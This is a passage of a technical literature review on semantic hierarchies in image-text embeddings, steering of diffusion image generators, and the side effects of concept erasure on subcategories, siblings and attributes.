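Ordinary CLIP may already have a similar hierarchy. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2024) uses the embedding of an empty text as the centre, because an empty caption fits any picture. The paper also introduces HierarCaps, a dataset that gives each image four captions of increasing detail, such as "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and a full sentence about a goat eating leaves. A language model wrote most of the 73,000 training examples, and the researchers corrected 1,000 test examples by hand.

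They repeated the walk on the test images and also checked whether the four captions were in the right order of distance from the centre. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is fully correct.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| CLIP, base size | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| The same CLIP after training on HierarCaps | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

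An order score of 0.89 means that about 5% of caption pairs are in the wrong order. CLIP's lead over MERU doesn't show that flat space is better, because CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The order score also mixes two kinds of generality. Only the step from "animal" to "goat" follows a taxonomy, while the later captions are longer and add details. CLIP's scores correlated at only 0.44 with the correct ones on HyperLex, which tests whether one word names a kind of another. This walk also only retrieves text.

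Luo and colleagues argue that earlier hyperbolic models ask too much of the radius (the distance from the centre). Training pulls a picture and its caption together, which makes their radii similar, but the hierarchy needs the radii to differ. Their model, AURORA, measures similarity by angle alone and leaves the radius free to represent generality. It treats q as a descendant of p if

radius(q) − radius(p) ≥ θ/β

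where θ is the angle between them and β is a constant. A descendant in a different direction therefore has to lie further out. Adding this rule to the training reduced the average tree-induced error on ImageNet from 3.74 to 3.62 links, a small gain.

Shortening an AURORA embedding without changing its direction would, by definition, produce an ancestor of the original point. But the embedding's similarity to every caption would stay the same, because similarity depends only on direction. A later stage would have to use the radius as well to turn the edit into a more general caption or picture. Luo and colleagues tested classification and retrieval, not generation.

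### Changing the radius of a generated picture

Two related methods do generate pictures from hyperbolic codes. They are designed to make many new pictures of a category from a single example, so they mostly try to keep the category the same. *The Euclidean Space is Evil* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2022) introduces the first, Hyperbolic Attribute Editing (HAE). HAE adds a hyperbolic stage to StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that draws a picture from a code in one pass.

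An encoder turns a photograph into a latent code for StyleGAN2, and a small network converts this code to a point in a 512-dimensional hyperbolic space. To edit the picture, HAE moves the point to a chosen radius. It then picks a random picture from the training categories, places that picture's point at the same radius, and moves the first point toward it by a set amount. Another small network converts the result back into a code for StyleGAN2.

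Li and colleagues trained these networks to reproduce each picture and to classify it correctly. The labels had no parent categories, so any hierarchy had to come from similarities between the pictures. They trained on 119 categories of animal faces, 85 of flowers and the faces of 1,802 people, and kept another 30, 17 and 572, respectively, for testing.

The edge of the space is at a radius of about 6.2. Edits at a radius above about 5 changed details such as posture but kept the category, while those below about 4 changed the category itself. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues generated 60 pictures for each test category of animal face, gave them the original picture's label and added them to a classifier's training data. If an edit had changed the animal, the label would be wrong and should make the classifier worse.

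| Radius | Variety of the pictures (LPIPS) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated pictures | – | 58.7% |
| 6.0 | 0.45 | 60.1% |
| 5.0 | 0.48 | 59.1% |
| 4.0 | 0.54 | 58.6% |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 54.1% |

LPIPS measures how different pictures look from each other. As the radius shrank, the pictures became more varied by this measure, but the labels became less useful. The pictures also became less realistic by the usual measure, so poor quality may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

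Some of this control seems to come from the geometry. Pulling StyleGAN2's own code toward its average instead changed the dog's category and posture together. A version of HAE trained in flat space produced animal faces that were slightly more realistic but less varied (LPIPS 0.51, against 0.56 for HAE). HAE probably doesn't share the near-flatness that Kim and colleagues found in MERU, because it works at radii up to 6.2, where curvature has a strong effect.

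The second method, from *HypDAE* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024), uses Stable Diffusion 2.1. It summarises a photograph with CLIP's image encoder, edits the summary in a hyperbolic space and gives the result to the diffusion model in place of a text prompt. The paper tests the method on birds as well as animals, flowers and human faces. The training labels can come from CLIP instead of people. For animal faces, fewer than half of CLIP's labels were correct, yet the results were about as good as with human labels.

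### A parent or a random relative?

In both methods, an edit at a smaller radius also moves the picture toward a randomly chosen target. The new picture could therefore be more general, in which case it would resemble the source and the target about equally, or it could just show the target's category. HypDAE's results on animal faces help to distinguish these two outcomes because they include the CLIP similarity of the generated pictures to both the source and the target.

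| Radius | Similarity to the source | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 77.4 | 69.6 |
| 5.5 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| 5.0 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| 4.5 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| 4.0 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| 3.0 | 67.9 | 77.0 |

The two similarities nearly swap between the first and last rows. At a radius of 3, the pictures resemble the target about as much as they resembled the source at 6.2. This looks like a move to a random related category rather than to a parent category. The two similarities are equal around a radius of 5, but the pictures there could be blends of two animals, or some could show one animal and some the other.

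A simple geometric effect may account for the change of category. An edit of fixed length turns a point through a larger angle when the point is closer to the centre. Two points at the same radius r and a distance s apart have an angle θ between them, where

sin(θ/2) = sinh(s/2) / sinh(r)

For s = 4, the angle is 2° at a radius of 6, 15° at a radius of 4 and 42° at a radius of 3. If direction determines the animal, the same edit could change a beagle's expression near the edge and turn the beagle into a fox closer to the center, even if nothing in the space corresponds to "dog".

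This may also be why the boundary is hard to locate. Li and colleagues advise HAE's users to try different radii and step sizes. For HypDAE, they report that the category changes at about 2.0 in one analysis and 4.5 in another.

Shrinking the radius without moving toward a target avoids this effect, but it makes the picture generic in the second sense, a loss of detail in a single image. In HAE, a picture moved to the centre becomes the average of all the training pictures, which would not raise the coverage score. The HAE paper's illustration has the same ambiguity. It describes the midpoint of a spaniel and a tiger as a feline with features of both, but a spaniel isn't a feline, and their shared parent category wouldn't have to look like a mixture of the two.

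HypDAE comes closest to widening the spread when it treats the shrunken point as a parent and draws several "children" from it. As the parent moves toward the centre, the children become more varied and less like the original photograph. But nobody seems to have checked whether a beagle's parent at a moderate radius still produces only dogs. The two WordNet scores could test this for animals that an ImageNet classifier can classify. Many breeds of dog and no cats would be much better evidence of a hierarchy than variety alone.

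Moving outward makes an image more specific, but as with captions, something has to determine the category. For images, the starting direction determines it, but the exact centre has no direction.

### Adding directions to a diffusion model

Adding a child-minus-parent direction, such as "poodle" minus "dog", would be a more direct test because it needs no special geometry. Recent work adds many kinds of vectors to diffusion models, but none of it seems to use this kind.

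*SHIFT* (2026) uses a similar method. It compares prompts such as "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and "an elephant", averages the difference in activations over many such pairs, and steers the generator with that average. The longer prompt describes a special case of the shorter one, so the difference has the form of a child minus its parent, but it changes only the style of a picture that shows an elephant either way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) also averages differences between prompts, for contrasts such as happy and sad or photograph and cartoon. It includes a search for the range of steering strengths that gives smooth changes, which would be useful for categories too.

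*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that learns a direction for a whole class from labelled examples and adds it to the denoising network's activations. As with whole-category averages in captioners, subtracting the direction for a dog breed could remove the dog itself as well as the features specific to its breed.

*ELROND* (2026) may be the best starting point for making images more specific. It generates 10,000 pictures of a concept, finds the main directions along which the model can vary them, and adds one of these directions to the embedding of the concept's word in the prompt. For "dog", some of the directions might correspond to breeds. Because the edit changes only one word's embedding, it can also target one of several subjects in a picture, which should limit unintended changes to other objects, such as a sofa, or to the background.

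Adding a constant vector can sometimes make a generator draw something that the prompt alone does not produce. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) optimises such a vector to match example pictures of a desired combination of concepts, and adds it either to the prompt's embedding or in the middle of the denoising network. For a taxonomy, this could help with a breed that the generator can draw but rarely does. Success wouldn't show that the model stores the breed as a separate difference from "dog", because the optimisation can use any direction that produces the desired images.

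An experiment with prompt embeddings also has to avoid a trivial success. Let e(poodle) and e(dog) be the embeddings of "a photo of a poodle" and "a photo of a dog". Subtracting the full difference between them gives

e(poodle) − (e(poodle) − e(dog)) = e(dog)

so the generator receives exactly the same input as if someone had typed "dog". To learn anything about the geometry, the researcher has to take the direction from one set of prompts and use it on another, such as "a poodle asleep on a red sofa". Typing "a dog asleep on a red sofa" is then the natural comparison. A good direction should produce a similar range of breeds, keep the dog asleep and leave the sofa red.

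## When a category is erased from an image generator, what else changes?

Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a copyrighted character. Most methods change the model's weights, so the edit is permanent and isn't steering. But researchers who test erasure have to check what else the generator has lost, and their checks are the largest measurements so far of whether editing one category also affects its subcategories, sibling categories and attributes.

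### Six methods on 79 objects

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEE from 79 COCO object categories, which they sorted into 11 parent categories such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can include its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

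Six erasure methods were applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each edited model generated four pictures per prompt. For every target, the erase set contains the target and everything below it in the hierarchy, and the preserve set contains everything else. Erasing "cup" should therefore also remove "blue cup" and 62 other variants. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images then checked what the pictures showed.

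These are the CLIP results, in per cent. The last column shows how often an attribute the prompt gave to the erased object appeared on another object.

| Model | Erase set | Preserve set | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
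| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Perfect erasure would bring the first column close to zero and leave the other two unchanged. The other three checkers gave similar figures.

Most of the erase set tests attributes such as colour rather than subcategories. Only the step from a parent category to an object, such as from "vehicle" to "car", resembles a step in WordNet's hierarchy.

### Erased parents with surviving children

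Saha and colleagues tested that step separately. They erased a parent category, prompted the model with that category's children and their variants, and checked whether the pictures still showed the parent category. The table gives the percentage of pictures that did, with the range across the six methods.

| Erased parent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 89.4–97.0 |
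| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7–94.8 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| Appliance | 91.0 | 87.8–91.0 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

Erasing "vehicle" therefore had almost no effect on cars and buses. In seven of the 11 parent categories, the figure stayed above 80% with every method. (Saha and colleagues write six in one place and eight in another, but their table shows seven.)

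Some of the 11 are not parents in the taxonomic sense. A teddy bear belongs to COCO's "indoor" group but isn't a kind of indoor, so there is no reason to expect that erasing the word would remove teddy bears. Yet "indoor" and "kitchen" had the largest drops, while the five clearest parents (the first five in the table) barely changed, so the effect on the children did not follow the taxonomy.

The likely reason is that these methods mainly change how the model responds to the word "vehicle", which the prompt "a car" doesn't contain. Indirect descriptions get around erasure too. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with "horse" erased can still draw a horse when the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack.

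The 80% figure doesn't apply to steering, because a steering vector changes the activations for whatever the model is processing, whether or not the prompt contains the parent's name. But a vector meant to remove "vehicle" from a generator's output is still worth testing on prompts that only say "bus".

### Damage to siblings

Effects on sibling categories were much larger. After four of the methods erased "cup", CLIP found a cup in fewer than 10% of the pictures that should have shown one, but accuracy on its sibling "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Accuracy across the whole preserve set dropped by 25 to 39 percentage points, with the largest drops for the concepts closest to the target.

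Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found the same local pattern with 25 ImageNet categories in five groups. Erasing "English springer" made the model worse at other dog breeds but had little effect on most of the trucks, instruments and buildings. Erasing one breed could damage a second more than erasing the second would damage the first. Two unrelated categories, "bell cote" and "oboe", got worse whatever was erased. The unedited model drew these recognisably only about 60% of the time, which suggests that weakly learned categories are easily damaged. If steering works the same way, it would damage rare breeds first.

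The two studies seem to disagree about distant concepts, since a drop of 25 points or more across the whole preserve set can't come from close neighbours alone. This may be partly because many of Saha and colleagues' targets included attributes. For example, erasing "blue couch" also stopped the models from drawing blue chairs. But shared attributes can't explain all of the difference, because erasing "large bed" damaged "red clock", which has no attribute in common with it.

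Newer methods explicitly protect sibling categories. *FADE*, from *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025), trains on pictures of similar categories, such as related retriever breeds, while erasing the target. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method removed German shepherds completely and kept an average accuracy of 77.8% on five other breeds, compared with 75.3% for *FADE*.

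Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable. They describe a concept by the region of activation space that its pictures occupy, and define κ as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Their theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, γ bounds the average shift in other concepts' activations, and L measures how strongly the output responds to those shifts. The estimated κ is 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". For equal ε and L, the minimum damage from erasing "dog" is therefore 3.3 times as large as from erasing "castle".

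Their experiments fit this. STEREO, the most thorough of the 13 methods they compared, reduced accuracy to only 1.8% on the neighbours of "dog" and 32% on those of "castle".

However, the neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador". A generator that never draws dogs can't draw labradors, so in a taxonomy, losing labradors isn't collateral damage. For "horse", the neighbour "mare" alone gives an overlap of 0.78, out of 0.81 for all seven neighbours. The SEE benchmark would count a missing labrador as a success, but Wang and colleagues count it as a loss. True siblings provide better evidence of collateral damage. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, STEREO visibly spoils donkeys after erasing "horse".

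Sometimes it isn't clear whether a related category should be erased too. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) tests tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers as concepts similar to "cat". A zoologist would call all of them cats, but most people who asked for a model without cats would probably want to keep the tigers. Researchers who study steering also have to decide what each category includes.

### Attributes that move to another object

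Saha and colleagues measured attribute leakage with prompts that named two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant, after erasing the first. The first object's attribute, such as the color blue, appeared on the second object in 52% to 61% of cases, compared with 35% before erasure. The increase of "17.13% to 26.08%" in the paper is therefore in percentage points, and the relative increase is about half to three quarters.

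Size leaked most often, but it already did in the unedited model. Colour leakage rose most on average, from 20% to between 46% and 50% with the four methods that Saha and colleagues broke down by attribute.

Cross-attention maps show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. In one example, they showed that the influence of "wooden" had moved from the erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

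This leakage differs from the kind that a confounded direction causes, where the vector itself contains the colour or the background. Here, the prompt still contains "wooden" after the bench has been erased, so the word has lost the object it described. A useful control would be to prompt the unedited model with a phrase such as "something wooden and a bird". An upward edit that turns a white poodle into a white dog should cause less of this leakage than deleting the dog, because the colour still has an animal to describe.

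Attention maps normally show concentrated attention for a word when its object appears in the picture and diffuse attention when it doesn't. After erasure, Saha and colleagues found the reverse. Attention for the target's name was scattered over irrelevant regions when the target still appeared and concentrated when it was gone. Methods with more scattered attention also failed more often, but a correlation across only six methods doesn't show that scattered attention causes the failures.

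### Erasing subtypes one at a time

If erasing "couch" leaves "red couch" intact, one could erase all the variants as well. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. When they erased the variants one after another, the target appeared less often. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, though two still drew something like a couch. In this comparison they scored only the target, so it's unclear how much the longer series of edits damaged other concepts.

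The advantage of erasing categories one at a time probably depends on refitting the weights after each step. Order doesn't matter with fixed steering vectors, because subtracting a and then b from an activation gives the same result as subtracting both together. It could matter if a researcher re-estimated each vector after the previous edit.

Erasing many child categories can also damage their parent category. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing 30 celebrities or 30 kinds of bird with several methods left the model unable to draw a coherent "person" or "bird". The same seems likely to happen with steering. If each of 30 child directions contained 3% of the parent's vector, subtracting all of them would remove 90% of it.

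Their remedy uses a right angle between the edit and the parent. They add a correction AB to a weight matrix W, where A and B are small matrices, so that an input h produces

Wh + ABh

They choose B so that Bh is zero for any h in the space spanned by the main components of the parent's text embeddings. They then freeze B and train only A, so the layer's response to those inputs doesn't change.

| Version | CLIP score for pictures of the parent |
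|---|---|
| Train both A and B | 25.19 |
| Freeze a random B | 26.08 |
| Freeze a B at right angles to the parent | 26.21 |

Most of the improvement came from freezing B, even at random values, and orthogonality added little. Tu and colleagues' results therefore only weakly support the idea that hierarchical orthogonality is what protects the parent category.

### What should replace the erased category?

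Many methods redirect the erased concept to another one. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a more general concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" (a particular, famous cat) became "cat", Snoopy became "dog" and Nemo became "fish". They started from pictures that the model had generated for "cat" prompts and added noise to them. Then they trained the model to make the same prediction for a prompt about Grumpy Cat as for the matching prompt about a cat:

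minimise ‖Φ(xₜ, "a cute little cat") − Φ̂(xₜ, "a cute little Grumpy Cat")‖

Here xₜ is the noisy picture, Φ is the original model's prediction and Φ̂ is the edited model's. If training succeeded perfectly, a prompt for Grumpy Cat would produce the same range of cats as a prompt for "cat". That would be a clean edit toward the more general category, although Kumari and colleagues did it by retraining the model and didn't measure the range of cats produced. They also tried replacing Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" (the cat family), and both worked well.

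More recent comparisons favour a sibling. In each of their five groups, Bui and colleagues erased one category with seven different replacements.

| Replacement for "English springer" or its counterpart | Result |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Least damage to other concepts, but the target often survived |
| A close sibling, such as "Clumber spaniel" | Best preservation among the replacements that worked |
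| The parent, such as "dog" | Some damage to siblings, and slightly weaker erasure |
| An unrelated concept or an empty prompt | More damage to related categories |

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five types of replacement on ten concepts, using the same erasure method throughout. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target strongly but did the most damage, while replacements that overlapped with the target did the least damage but suppressed it least effectively. Siblings that lack the target's defining attributes gave the best balance. The direct parent wasn't tested as a separate type. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a replacement close to the target needs smaller changes to the weights but may be so close that the target survives.

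This preference for siblings shouldn't carry over to upward steering. If "truck" perfectly replaced "garbage truck", the model would still sometimes draw a garbage truck, which is a failure for erasure but correct for an upward edit. Bui and colleagues' main score also counts the target as present if it is among an image classifier's top five guesses, which could easily happen with a picture of another kind of truck. An edit that turned every springer spaniel into a Clumber spaniel would do well at erasure, but it would replace one breed with another instead of with a more general category.

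*SELECT* tested which layers carried an erasure by copying one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original. The effect was spread over more layers for "dog" than for "corgi", and it depended more on the choice of replacement. The same relationship held across the study's 100 object concepts. If steering behaves similarly, editing a single layer may be enough for a breed but too weak for "dog" or "animal".

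### Pushing from child to parent while the generator runs

Erasure research also has an example of something that the steering papers on image generators lack, a push along the difference between a child and its parent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, leave the weights of the generator FLUX unchanged. At each step, FLUX predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to move the noisy picture. Their method, DVE, also computes the velocities for the child's name and the parent's name, and takes the difference:

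Δ = v_parent − v_child

It then measures how far the user's velocity points along this difference, s = v · Δ/‖Δ‖. If s is below a threshold τ, DVE changes the velocity to

v′ = v + γ(τ − s)Δ/‖Δ‖

With τ = 0 and γ = 1, this is a projection that removes exactly the part of v that points toward the child. The experiments used τ = −15 and γ = 3. With these settings, a velocity with s = −25 moves up by 30 to 5, slightly on the parent's side, while one with s = −10 doesn't change.

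Zhang and colleagues tested DVE on 12 ImageNet objects, replacing each with its parent category. A classifier recognised the target in only 3.3% of the pictures, down from about 88%, and accuracy on other objects was 86.3%. On the same test, the retraining method of Kumari and colleagues left the target recognisable in 4.2% of the pictures, with 81.6% accuracy on other objects. So a parent-minus-child push can remove a specific category at run time with little damage to other objects. The scores don't show whether the new pictures cover the parent category, with many different breeds for example, or mostly show one sibling category.

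The threshold matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared DVE with a version that always added the difference, using the same strength (γ = 2) and prompts that tend to produce nudity.

| Version | Exposed body parts detected | Match with the prompt (CLIP score) | Image quality (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 605 | 30.9 | 21.3 |
| Correct only below the threshold (τ = 0) | 155 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
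| Always add the difference | 22 | 24.8 | 41.5 |

Ordinary steering, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction to every input, is closest to the method in the last row, which erased the most but made pictures for ordinary prompts much worse. The researchers also tried computing one difference for each time step in advance, averaged over two prompts. These differences are closer to ordinary steering vectors than differences recomputed for each picture. With its own settings for γ and τ, this version let through 226 body parts, against 146 for the standard method, and its image quality was lower (FID 25.3 against 21.7).

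Among the 13 methods Wang and colleagues tested, some that act at run time damaged neighbouring categories about as badly as aggressive retraining. SEOT, also a run-time method, kept 85% accuracy on neighbours, but the target still reappeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO. One advantage of steering is that a researcher can switch a vector off, whereas a weight edit affects every later prompt. Damage to corgis therefore only matters if the poodle vector is still active when someone asks for a corgi.
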